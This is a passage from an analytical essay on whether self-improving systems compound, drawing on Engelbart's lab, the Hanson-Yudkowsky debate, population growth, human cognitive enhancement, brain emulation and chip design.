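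Engelbart planned to take the quickest gains first and use them to pursue the harder ones. He wanted to start with computer programmers. A program either works or fails, so a team can easily tell whether it is getting better at programming. His researchers would also spend much of their time programming, so the tools they built for programmers would speed up their own research. Engelbart called this the "regenerative" feature of the plan, because the researchers were "developing better tools for a class to which they themselves belong".

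Engelbart recommended a group of four to six people who would work on getting better at whatever programming their research required. He had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but now preferred to build something quick and rough and see what it made possible. If nobody could see an obvious gain after a year or so, a more scientific approach would follow. This saved effort, but the plan included little that would later show how fast the self-improvement loop was running. The report's most striking figure, that three people using the system together might be ten times as effective as three people without it, comes from a fictional character showing a visitor around.

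Engelbart later described the idea using three kinds of activity, which the Doug Engelbart Institute labels A, B and C. For a carmaker, A is building cars. B is improving how the company builds them, for example by redesigning the production line. C is improving B, perhaps by finding a way to try out a new production line in weeks instead of months. *Bootstrapping Organizations Into the 21st Century* urges every organisation to run at least a permanent B activity and to work on its ability to improve.

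The three levels form a closed loop, and improvement compounds steadily, only if the results help the people doing C. If C just adds a fixed amount to the pace of B each year, and B's pace sets how fast A improves, then A rises with the square of time, which corresponds to a growth exponent of 0.5. Engelbart's group met the condition for compounding, at least in principle, because the same people built the tools, used them and worked out how to build them.

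Engelbart also proposed that organisations pool their C activities, since they face many of the same problems in that work even when their customers have nothing in common. He evidently did not expect one organisation to get very far alone.

### From demonstration to dispersal

The laboratory received funding in 1963. According to the Computer History Museum, much of it came through Bob Taylor, first at NASA and then at ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, a history of the group, notes that Engelbart's method, which he called "bootstrapping", also gave him quick results to show the military agencies that paid for the work.

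The group's main product was NLS, a system that combined text editing, linked documents and shared work on a screen. The Doug Engelbart Institute says that everyone on the team, including managers and support staff, worked with the group's own tools, and it credits this practice for much of the laboratory's unusually creative record. The institute exists to promote Engelbart's ideas, so it is not neutral, but the record is impressive. In December 1968 Engelbart showed NLS to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The 90-minute demonstration included the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, at a time when most programmers still used punched cards.

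Engelbart had few competitors at the start. In *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (2002), he recalls that he once applied to Stanford to help develop courses in computer design. The university replied that computing was "only a service activity" and that it never expected to teach it.

The laboratory's lead did not last. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Several members moved to Xerox's new research centre in Palo Alto, including Bill English, who had built the first mouse (SRI owned the patent on the mouse). Xerox developed the ideas into a personal computer with windows and icons, which inspired Apple. The federal government stopped paying for Engelbart's system in 1976. According to the introduction to *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*, he worked at the computer services company Tymshare from January 1977 to March 1984, then moved to McDonnell Douglas,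 which had bought Tymshare.

Some of what went wrong at Engelbart's laboratory was due to lost funding rather than a failure of the self-improvement loop. But the group first had most of a decade of growing support, and nothing in the record suggests that its improvements accelerated in that time or that better tools made it less dependent on outside money.

### Why the loop did not run away

Hanson brought up this history in November 2008, after describing an imaginary company called UberTool. The company picks a set of tools that help to improve one another, keeps its best inventions to itself and repeats the cycle until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this could work. He wrote that such loops are common but usually run out quickly. By his count, only three changes had raised the world's growth rate substantially and for long: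 the arrival of humans, farming and industry.

Engelbart came closer to UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew of. He saw early that computer tools could improve each other unusually well, he knew in some detail what they would look like, and he led a skilled team for years. Yet the tools did not seem to make his team radically productive, even at improving its tools. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single one, to do what UberTool could not.

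Yudkowsky replied that the tools helped people handle text but did not change the part of the improver that mattered most, the brain processes that produced ideas, which nobody understood. He added that a mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click would have been different. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20 per cent more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2 per cent. Speeding up typing is like speeding up the design stage of a project that still has to wait for its test. If typing takes a tenth of the total time, even instant typing makes the whole job only 11 per cent faster.

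Yudkowsky also thought that Engelbart had designed for people like himself. In his view, software could not turn an average user into an Engelbart, and most organisations do not take as much care over their tools as Engelbart did. He cited the shutdown menu in Microsoft's Windows Vista, which took 43 people more than a year and was still unimpressive.

He also argued that a laboratory depends on imports. Even if it writes better software, it still buys its chips and electricity and gets most of its ideas from elsewhere. If it creates 1 per cent of the progress it relies on, making its own staff 50 per cent more productive speeds up that progress by only 0.5 per cent. Keeping its tools secret would not help, because the outside world would still supply the other 99 per cent.

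Hanson found these gains implausibly small. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10 per cent more productive than one in 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only gains that go into the next round of tools count, and that most office work produces none. Some good programmers still preferred Emacs, a keyboard-controlled text editor, and he doubted that computer science would be far behind if nobody had invented the mouse.

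Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had measurements. The 10 per cent figure looks much too low for programmers, who can now test a change in seconds instead of handing in a stack of punch cards and waiting. But even a large gain can happen only once, so Hanson could be right about its size and Yudkowsky right that it did not compound.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests, since Yudkowsky's argument about imports is close to Hanson's view. But Yudkowsky thought an AI could escape this dependence on imports by doing for itself more and more of the intellectual work that Engelbart had to get from others.

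### Many small pieces, most of them imported

Hanson also based his doubts about this on research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Big ideas with wide uses are rare, and they usually need a lot of small ones before they are useful in practice. A working tool may depend on thousands of such details, which accumulate in a large community of builders and users. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so Hanson expected a better general method of thinking to be especially rare and especially dependent on supporting details.

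No single group finds most of those details, so each has to get them from others. Hanson thought futurists systematically underrate this dependence. They imagine space colonies that make everything they need, although a self-sufficient colony under the sea or in Antarctica would be easier to build and hardly anyone wants to build one. Small isolated groups become more capable over time, but they stay far behind small groups that trade, which also improve.

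People who import improvements also benefit from doing things the way others do. A new technology tends to appear in many forms, then settle on a few standards that let everyone share improvements. Groups that stick to unusual designs fall behind, and Hanson counted Engelbart's tools among the designs that could have become standard but didn't.

An equation in which two quantities speed each other up can easily produce explosive growth, but Hanson objected that a real economy has dozens of interacting factors, some of which slow growth. The usual result is exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

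Yudkowsky replied that a well-designed mind would need little from outside, only a few programmers to teach it and, later, the huge store of data on the internet. He also argued that AIs would find it hard to trade knowledge. If two systems with different designs each learned what an apple is, they would store the idea in different forms, and neither could use the other's version. A project that found a powerful method would therefore have less to gain from sharing.

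Language models have since supported part of each view. They got most of their knowledge from data that anyone could collect, as Yudkowsky expected. But they needed an enormous amount of it, much as Hanson predicted when he said an AI would have to inherit "big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Trading knowledge has not proved so hard either. Models of different designs can exchange information in ordinary English, and developers train new models on text that older ones generated.

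### Groups that did pull ahead

If nobody gets far alone, one group should rarely leave all the others behind. But it has happened, and Hanson listed conditions that make it more likely. Success may depend on a few crucial choices, for instance, or early winners may gain resources that help them win again. A lead also grows when rivals learn little about each other's work.

Hanson's most extreme example was the origin of life, since our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Humans later left chimpanzees behind almost as completely. He attributed this to language and culture, which let people accumulate discoveries that chimpanzees could not copy. Chimpanzees also had little to offer in trade. Farming and industry gave their pioneers a smaller advantage, and latecomers still made large gains. He thought this was mainly because information had begun to leak more easily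 between groups.

Yudkowsky pointed to the Manhattan Project, which briefly made the United States the only country with atomic bombs. The Soviet Union tested its own four years later, with help from spies. The American lead came from a huge budget and physicists from all over Europe. It didn't come from self-improvement, because owning a bomb did little to help anyone design the next one.

A lead can last longer in investing. Yudkowsky mentioned Warren Buffett, whose company, Berkshire Hathaway, has earned about 20 per cent a year since 1965, roughly twice the return of the American stock market. One group's gains compounded even though rivals could read about its methods for decades. But the profits come from businesses that other people built, and having more money did not make Buffett better at choosing them.

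In these cases, how far a group pulled ahead depended largely on whether others could copy it. Engelbart's staff took his ideas with them when they left, and anyone at the 1968 demonstration could see what to aim for. But this pattern also shows a limit to Hanson's argument. Humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees because they shared knowledge with each other and not with chimpanzees. A large group of AIs that shared everything among themselves and little with outsiders could pull ahead in the same way, without needing a single brilliant insight.

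### Humanity as the improving system

Yudkowsky's two explanations of Engelbart's failure lead to different predictions about humanity as a whole. If the only problem was that the laboratory imported its ideas, humanity's self-improvement loop should be strong, because humanity imports no ideas from anyone. If the problem was the fixed human brain, humanity's loop would be stronger than the laboratory's only because it includes more brains.

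The economist Michael Kremer tested something close to this in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* summarises the result, population growth sped up enormously over the last million years, and its rate was roughly proportional to the number of people alive at the time. Kremer's explanation takes three steps:

1. Each person has some small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. Twice as many people therefore improve technology at twice the rate.
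2. For most of history, better technology meant more food, and more food meant more surviving children. Average living standards hardly rose, so population kept pace with technology.
3. The growth rate of population was therefore proportional to population itself. With P for population, this gives dP/dt = kP².

That is a growth exponent of 2, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. It is a closed loop in which technology produces more brains without improving any of them.

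Kremer found further support in places that rising seas cut off from each other at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the combined landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed, in order of size, by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the population had died out. These places illustrate Hanson's argument about shared knowledge especially clearly, because their people had similar brains but could draw on very different numbers of other people's ideas.

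Estimates of prehistoric populations are rough, and five regions make a small sample. Europe and Asia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming, which would have favoured them anyway. Still, the acceleration over thousands of years is too large for errors in the early figures to explain.

The acceleration in population growth ended within living memory. The world's population took 123 years to go from one billion to two, but only 47 to go from two to four. The next doubling, to eight billion, took 48 years and ended in 2022. If it had taken half as long as the one before, it would have ended by about 1998. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to the historical figures and calculated that population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has now passed, and a little over eight billion people are alive.

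As people grew richer, they chose to have fewer children, so better technology stopped producing more inventors. Population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent, although neither food nor inventions ran out. The loop broke at the link from the gain back to the improver, which Engelbart's tools had also failed to strengthen.

Technology has kept advancing since then, but it has needed growing inputs. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that new ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are discovered. In his model, a constant number of researchers could not sustain even exponential progress, and technology has grown exponentially because the number of people working on it has too. By this account, modern growth is far from self-sustaining acceleration.

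### Science as a self-improving system

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, used science as an argument against runaway AI in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Science constantly improves its own tools. For example, quantum physics led to lasers, which made new experiments in quantum physics possible. Yet Chollet judged that physics made about as much progress between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, even though the number of researchers doubled every 15 to 20 years and their computers became vastly faster. At that rate, the number of researchers grows roughly six to ten times larger in half a century.

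Chollet gave several reasons why more effort did not bring more progress. The founders of a field make the easiest discoveries. Coordination gets harder as a field grows, since ten researchers form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950. New researchers also have more to learn before they can contribute, and they end up knowing a narrower part of the subject. Chollet expected a self-improving AI to meet similar bottlenecks, so that its progress would be roughly linear or level off.

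Whether progress is linear depends on how it is measured. There is no agreed unit of scientific progress, and steady progress on one scale may be exponential on another, as with chess ratings. The comparison of inputs is harder to dismiss because, whatever the right scale is, a large rise in researchers and computing power did not bring a visible acceleration. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues have measured a similar decline in research productivity in several industries.

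In *A Reply to Francois Chollet on Intelligence Explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that world output has grown exponentially, which contradicts Chollet's general claim that self-improving systems do not grow exponentially in practice. That is a fair correction, but the growth rate of world output has not risen since the 1960s, so it does not support an explosion either.

Yudkowsky largely accepted Chollet's description of science in recent decades. He blamed human bureaucracies for much of the slowdown and did not expect a single unified AI to obstruct itself in the same way. He also did not think people could learn much from science about how other kinds of mind would scale. Human brains do not grow to hold more knowledge, and each new scientist has to start learning from scratch, whereas an AI could copy what it already knew.

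This deals with some of Chollet's obstacles better than others. Coordination and training take a lot of time and effort because scientists are separate people with brains of a fixed size, and an AI might avoid much of that work. But if the easiest discoveries are made first, the remaining ones will be harder for an AI too. The historical record cannot show how much of the slowdown each obstacle caused, because each generation of scientists has had better instruments and more colleagues but not better brains.

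## Attempts to improve the human brain

Humans designed the compilers, EURISKO and Engelbart's tools, but have hardly changed the design of their own brains. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and there is little sign that a newborn's brain today is better than one from 50,000 years ago. One reason is that nobody can copy a brain, change the copy and compare the two. Teachers, chemists and geneticists can still change brains to some extent, and researchers have measured how much this helps, which makes it possible to ask whether one gain makes the next easier.

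### Evolution

Natural selection improved brains long before people tried to. It keeps the gene variants whose carriers leave the most offspring, but the traits it produces rarely make selection itself faster or more effective. Good eyes, for example, help an animal survive, but they don't make the next mutation more useful or the next generation arrive sooner. Yudkowsky noted a few exceptions, such as sexual reproduction, which evolved and lets selection combine useful mutations that arose in different animals. Brains did not speed up selection until people began to breed plants and animals, but they did not breed people to be better at it.

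Yudkowsky infers from the evolution of apes into humans that returns on better brain design were not diminishing steeply, and that an intelligent designer should find more large gains within reach. Brain volume in the human lineage roughly tripled over the last three million years, from about 450 to 1,350 cubic centimetres. That is some 120,000 generations, and a short time compared with the more than 500 million years since the first animal brains. Natural selection has no foresight, and selection pressure was presumably not much stronger than before. The end of the process still produced a species that could fly to the Moon, although progress should have slowed if each improvement had been much harder to find than the last.

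Hanson replies that language and culture made most of the difference, which implies that human and chimpanzee brains differ less than the two species' achievements do. In a comment reprinted in his and Hanson's collection, Yudkowsky partly agrees. He attributes much of humanity's success to "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next effort. The AI researcher Paul Christiano raised a different objection in 2018. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so many easy gains were still available when that skill became useful. AI developers try to make their systems useful from the beginning, so they should expect capabilities to rise more smoothly.

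It is also unclear how much of the step was a change of design. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate brain of that size. But size alone is not enough either, because elephants have more neurons than humans, an estimated 257 billion according to a figure cited in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

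Yudkowsky's inference is reasonable evidence that natural selection could make large gains without foresight. It is weaker evidence about whether improvement compounds, because selection did not get better at improving brains as the brains got better.

### Schooling

Education is the most thoroughly tested way of raising intelligence. People who score well on intelligence tests tend to stay in school longer, so simply comparing people with more and less schooling exaggerates education's effect. *How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled studies of 615,812 people that used one of three methods to get around this problem. The gains below are in IQ points, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of 15.

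| Who the studies compare | Gain per extra year of education |
|---|---|
| People with similar earlier test scores who then had more or less education | 1.2 |
| People who were at school before and after a law required them to stay longer | 2.1 |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |

Norway added two years of compulsory schooling in the 1960s, but municipalities made the change at different times. Men who took the army's intelligence test scored about 3.7 points higher for each extra year of schooling.

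The figure of 5.2 is the least secure. It comes from children aged about 10, and nobody has checked whether the gain lasts into adulthood. The gain was also larger on tests of material that schools teach directly (6.2 points) than on other tests (3.8). The smaller effects seem to last. Gains from changes in the law showed no sign of fading by age 71, though gains in the comparisons that control for earlier scores fell from 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at 83.

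Two unknowns about education matter a lot for compounding. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no rigorous study of whether the gains from schooling add up over many years, and they suspect that each further year does less. They also could not tell whether education improves general ability or a collection of narrower skills.

Extra schooling does not seem to change the brain's structure in ways that scans can detect decades later. *No effect of additional education on long-term brain structure* compares brain scans of people who were and were not subject to a 1972 British reform that raised the school-leaving age from 15 to 16, and finds no difference on any structural measure. More educated people do have slightly larger brains, but *Reevaluating the Role of Education in Cognitive Decline and Brain Aging*, which covers 33 countries, attributes part of this difference to who stays in school. Education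 correlated more strongly with the volume inside the skull, which stops growing in childhood, than with the size of regions involved in memory.

In the terms used here, schooling looks like a better design process running on the same substrate. Educated people can design better schools, so the loop is partly closed. But every generation has to start from the beginning and spends a decade or two catching up.

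### A century of rising scores

If more intelligence made further gains much easier, we should have seen this in the twentieth century. The psychologists Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled intelligence test results from nearly four million people in 31 countries and found that scores rose by about 2.8 points a decade between 1909 and 2013. At that rate, scores rise 28 points in a century, so an average person today would score higher than about 97 per cent of people a century earlier.

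Few researchers think the rise in IQ scores reflects an equal rise in intelligence. James Flynn, after whom the Flynn effect is named, did not believe that most of our great-grandparents were intellectually disabled, as their scores would suggest by today's norms. He argued that modern life had taught people to classify things and reason about abstract cases, which are skills that raise test scores. Better nutrition and health probably raised scores too.

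Whether or not the gains were real, they did not accelerate, and in several rich countries they have slowed or reversed. Norwegian conscripts born after the mid-1970s scored lower on intelligence tests than those born just before. In 2018 the economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found the same rise and fall between brothers, which suggests that the cause was a change in surroundings rather than in genes or in which families had more children. People could not use the extra ability to keep the rise going because nobody knows exactly what caused it.

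### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Drugs act faster than schooling but improve cognition less. In 2020 the psychologist Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled trials of stimulants in healthy adults. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved performance by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12, while amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, the two improvements would be about 3 and 2 points, though the trials used specific tests of memory and attention.

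Even these gains may not help with hard problems. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers a puzzle in which they had to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Volunteers on the drugs worked longer and made more moves, but each move achieved less. Research on how to improve a brain is probably more like this puzzle than like a memory test.

The evidence for brain stimulation is weaker still. In 2015, Jared Horvath and colleagues pooled trials of a single session of weak current through the scalp and found no reliable effect on any mental ability. Other researchers objected that the trials were too different to pool.

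The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg gave a general reason to expect little from simple changes to the brain. If a bit more of some chemical made brains work better without any drawback, evolution would probably have supplied it. The argument has exceptions because some drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burned more energy would have been dangerous in a famine but is not a problem where food is plentiful.

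### Choosing embryos

Embryo selection changes which genes a future brain will have. In vitro fertilisation usually gives a couple several embryos, and a laboratory can read the DNA of each. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it correlated with a trait in earlier studies. The parents choose the embryo with the highest score for implantation.

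Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much embryo selection might raise intelligence. They assumed that siblings' predicted scores have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The best of ten random draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 11.5 points. They still expected the impact over 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)".

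No such predictor existed. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used a real score and simulated the embryos of 500 couples. Choosing the best of ten embryos gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing the best of five, a more typical number of embryos, gained about 2.5.

The published estimates differ mainly in the assumed accuracy of the genetic score. Siblings vary genetically about half as much as the population does, so if the score explains a share v of the differences in IQ, the best of ten embryos gains roughly 1.54 × 15 × √(v/2) points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* took v to be at least 33 per cent, based on how much common gene variants might explain in total. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* used 14 per cent, from a large sibling study, as the maximum for an ideal score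 of this kind.

| Estimate | Share explained (v) | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% (implied) | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* | 33% | 9 |
| *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* | 14% | 6 |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | 3 |

Newer scores do better than the one from 2019. One commercial score explains about 16 per cent of the differences on a short reasoning test, which corresponds to roughly 6 points, or perhaps 7 after allowing for the test's imprecision.

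More effort brings steeply diminishing returns. The gain rises with the square root of v, so a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain. The gain rises even more slowly with the number of embryos, and choosing from 1,000 gains only 1.7 times as much as choosing from ten.

These are also averages over many couples, and any one child could turn out very differently. Karavani and colleagues give an example that assumes a much more accurate score than theirs. The chosen child has an expected IQ of 106, but would still have about a one in four chance of scoring below 100. They also checked predictions of height in 28 large families whose children had grown up. Scores for height are far more accurate than scores for IQ, but Science News' *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work* reports that the child they ranked tallest was the tallest in only seven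 families. In five, that child was shorter than the family average.

Suppose the gain is real and every future geneticist gets it. A child chosen as an embryo today will start research in about 25 years. If that generation then quadrupled the share of IQ differences that the scores explain, its own children would gain 6 points instead of 3, but they would not start research until about 50 years from now. Meanwhile, everyone else would keep improving the scores. The share that the best scores explain has already roughly quadrupled since 2019 because of bigger samples and better statistics, before any child chosen this way could have contributed. Most of the progress comes from shared knowledge, and hardly any comes from improved brains.

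Shulman and Bostrom expected larger effects if scientists could make eggs and sperm from stem cells. A laboratory could then breed from its best embryos without waiting for them to grow up, and fit several generations of selection into a few years. But every round would use the same score to choose embryos, much as a compiler that compiles itself uses the same list of optimisations. Any improvement to the score between rounds would have to come from researchers, since the embryos couldn't contribute.

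### Running a brain as software

Brains grow slowly, cannot be copied and are hard to access. These all seem to be limits of biological tissue, which is the main reason to think the substrate matters. Neurons send at most a few hundred signals a second, whereas transistors switch billions of times. The skull also limits the size of a brain, but a data centre can add chips. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) expects such limits to make any enhancement that keeps a biological core "at best a first stage" of an intelligence explosion.

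Whole brain emulation would keep the brain's design but run it on a computer, which would require researchers to map the brain's structure in enough detail. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish this from simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would contain the memory, or report that it had none, because it reproduces the processes inside the brain.

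Moving a human mind from a brain to a computer would bring some advantages immediately. An emulated person could think ten or a thousand times faster on fast enough hardware. Anyone with spare computers could copy the best researcher in a field. An experimenter could also pause an emulation, change any connection, see what happened and restore the old version if the change did harm.

A brain has something like a hundred trillion connections, and a complete list of their strengths would not reveal which ones to change. The list would explain a mind about as poorly as a compiled program's machine code explains what its programmer intended. Chalmers makes a related point by asking whether a method is "extendible", meaning that improving it produces more intelligent systems. Reproduction isn't obviously extendible, and neither is emulation, since beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of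 a brain is no more intelligent. He does expect emulation to help indirectly, for example if fast emulations worked on other kinds of AI.

A team of neuroscientists looking for a way to improve memory might spend 12 months on each project, with nine months of reading, planning and analysing and three months of waiting while their equipment grows cells and images tissue. If emulations of the same people worked ten times faster with the same equipment, the nine months would shrink to 0.9 but the three months of waiting would not change. Each project would then take 3.9 months, so the team would finish projects about three times as fast. Even at a thousand times human speed, it would finish them less than four times as fast.

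Three months in the laboratory would feel like two and a half years to the emulated team. They would surely use some of that time to plan better experiments, so they might need fewer of them and finish sooner than estimated here. But their minds have the same design as before, so if later projects are equally hard, the tenth will take as long as the first. Emulation gives them a large one-off speed-up but doesn't make their progress compound.

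This changes if they can experiment on emulations. The brain they want to improve is then software too, so much of their experimental work speeds up along with them. A test that needs a year of learning would take about five weeks. Raising an edited mind from birth to the age of 25 would take two and a half years, and they could raise many versions at once. Unlike schools or embryo selection, a successful edit could be applied directly to the researchers' own minds, helping them find the next one.

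How fast self-improvement would then run depends on how many useful edits there are and how hard they are to find. EURISKO could edit nearly all of its own code, but most of its edits were useless or harmful. The emulated scientists would have far more insight than EURISKO, but they would understand the brains they were editing far less well than Lenat understood Lisp. There is also a moral limit, because every failed edit could harm someone if, as Chalmers argues, a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have a mind in the full sense.

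### Chalmers's proportionality premise

Chalmers sets out what Good's argument requires. Let AI₁ be the first system more intelligent than any human. If AI₁ can make a system, AI₂, whose proportional lead over AI₁ is at least as large as AI₁'s lead over its makers, then AI₂ can do the same in turn, and the sequence eventually goes far beyond human intelligence.

The crucial step in the argument is the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings at least proportionally more skill at design. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to become a hundred times as intelligent. That would take 49 years if each generation lasted a year, but more than 1,200 years if each had to grow up before designing the next, as human designers do.

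Like the growth exponent, the thesis depends on the scale, and IQ has no true zero from which to measure proportions. Chalmers accepts that the argument fails on some scales, but he also restates it without a measure of intelligence. This version requires only some ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability and that correlates with other abilities people care about. It is easier to test because programming skill is much easier to measure than intelligence.

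Chalmers considers three ways the sequence could fail to take off. Humans might already be close to the highest possible intelligence, which he finds unlikely because evolution would have had to stop near the maximum by chance. Humans might be just short of the level needed to build anything better. Or each gain might be smaller than the last. He takes this last possibility most seriously, and his main reply is that Alan Turing was not very different from an average person, yet Turing's designs led to the computer, while the average person's led to nothing important.

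According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, Thorstad argues that comparing Turing with an average person is weak support for a claim as strong as the proportionality thesis. The comparison is also a bit unfair to the average person, because Turing had mathematical training and a century of work in logic to build on, and without them the same brain would have designed no computer. The comparison may show that small differences matter a lot at the frontier of a field, but the proportionality thesis also requires that the advantage persist as each generation takes on a harder problem.

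The measured gains in human brains do not settle the question either, because they are too small and too slow, and most went to people who never tried to improve a brain. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will, since people or their machines might decide not to build a successor. He added that a limited rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

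### Hanson's economy of copies

Hanson has written about emulations since the 1990s and published a book about them, *The Age of Em*, in 2016. He expects them to transform the economy without anyone improving the design of the mind. Engineers can run an old program on a new machine by reproducing what each basic instruction does, without understanding how the program works. Hanson thinks they could do the same with a brain, and that they would still understand its workings so poorly that they would make only minor adjustments to early emulations.

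Growth would come from copying skilled workers. Training a surgeon takes decades, but a copy of a trained surgeon would cost little more than the computer it runs on. The supply of skilled workers could grow as fast as factories build hardware, and some of those workers would build more factories. Hanson guesses that the economy might double every month or so, compared with every 15 to 20 years today.

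Hanson's scenario would restore the loop that Kremer described, in which better technology produces more inventors. That loop broke when richer families chose to have fewer children. In Hanson's version, the new inventors would also be fully trained from the start. The scenario is the best argument that the substrate matters, because the same minds using the same methods could go from slow growth to very fast growth. But factories, energy and raw materials would still limit the pace of growth.

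Hanson expects the gains from brain emulation to spread through the whole economy, since emulations would trade and specialise as people do. Carl Shulman was less sure. In a guest post included in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, he argued that the first successful project could copy its best engineers many times and use them to improve its software before rivals caught up.

### How close emulation is

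Nobody has emulated even the simplest brain to the standard that Zanichelli and colleagues set. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

Mapping has made the most progress. Scientists have complete wiring diagrams of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the adult fruit fly, which has well over 100,000. In the mouse they have reconstructed one cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. In a similar volume of human cortex, about 0.00007 per cent of the brain, they have fully checked only 104 of roughly 16,000 neurons.

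AI has helped make brain mapping cheaper. Software now does most of the neuron tracing that people once did by hand, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in the first worm mapped to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost more than $8 trillion, and storing the images would take over two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

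Raw processing power is less of an obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that a single modern chip is fast enough to run a simplified mouse brain. But the simulation would need one to two terabytes of memory, and the chip has 0.288 terabytes. If the work is spread over many chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck.

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or how each one responds. Researchers have to record living brains to learn that, and they have never captured more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. They have recorded about 80 per cent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and about half of the worm's neurons, usually too slowly to see individual signals. Physical limits may rule out such recordings across a mammal's whole brain for the foreseeable future. Researchers also don't know which details matter, since hormones,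 supporting cells and slow chemical signals may all be necessary.

Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend learning the rules by which structure determines function in small animals, where scientists can measure both, and then applying those rules to larger brains. If they are right, emulating a human brain will take more understanding than Hanson assumed. An editor would need some of that same understanding to tell a good change from a bad one.

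## Computers used to design faster computers

Most of the obstacles that make brains hard to improve don't apply to computer chips. Engineers have the complete design of every chip they make, can copy it exactly, and can test a change in simulation before they build anything. Their design software runs on earlier chips, so better chips allow better design tools. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives this as an older example of the kind of feedback that AI research may now be entering. The loop has run for about half a century, which makes it the longest record of computers being used to improve computers.

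### How chips help to design chips

Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a circuit, and engineers drew its layout by hand. At one transistor a second, drawing a chip with 114 billion of them would take about 3,600 years. Software now does nearly all of this work:

1. Engineers describe in code what the chip should do, and a program turns the description into a network of logic gates, the small circuits that do the computing.
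2. Other programs choose a position for each gate and a route for each wire.
3. Simulators check that the design does what the engineers intended and that signals arrive on time.
4. More software calculates the masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the pattern onto silicon.

Faster chips speed up every step. In 2023, for example, Nvidia announced software for the fourth step that let 500 of its own systems do the work of 40,000 conventional ones. A mask that used to take two weeks to process could be ready overnight.

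But the next chip also takes more work to design. If it has twice as many transistors and the computers are twice as fast, any task that grows in proportion to the number of transistors takes as long as before. The work of checking the design tends to grow faster, because every extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a chip can be in. A simulator that runs 1,000 clock cycles a second needs about five weeks to reproduce one second of a three-gigahertz chip's operation. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14 per cent of chip projects needed just one attempt at manufacture, down from 24 per cent two years earlier. Much of each gain in computing power therefore went into designing and checking a more complex chip, and the time between generations did not shrink.

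### The rising cost of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up this pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

In a 2017 working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues estimated how many researchers the chip industry's research spending could have hired. They added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average earnings of college-educated men. They assumed that chip density grew at a constant 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which matches a doubling every two years. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by the estimated number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate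 stayed the same, so productivity fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

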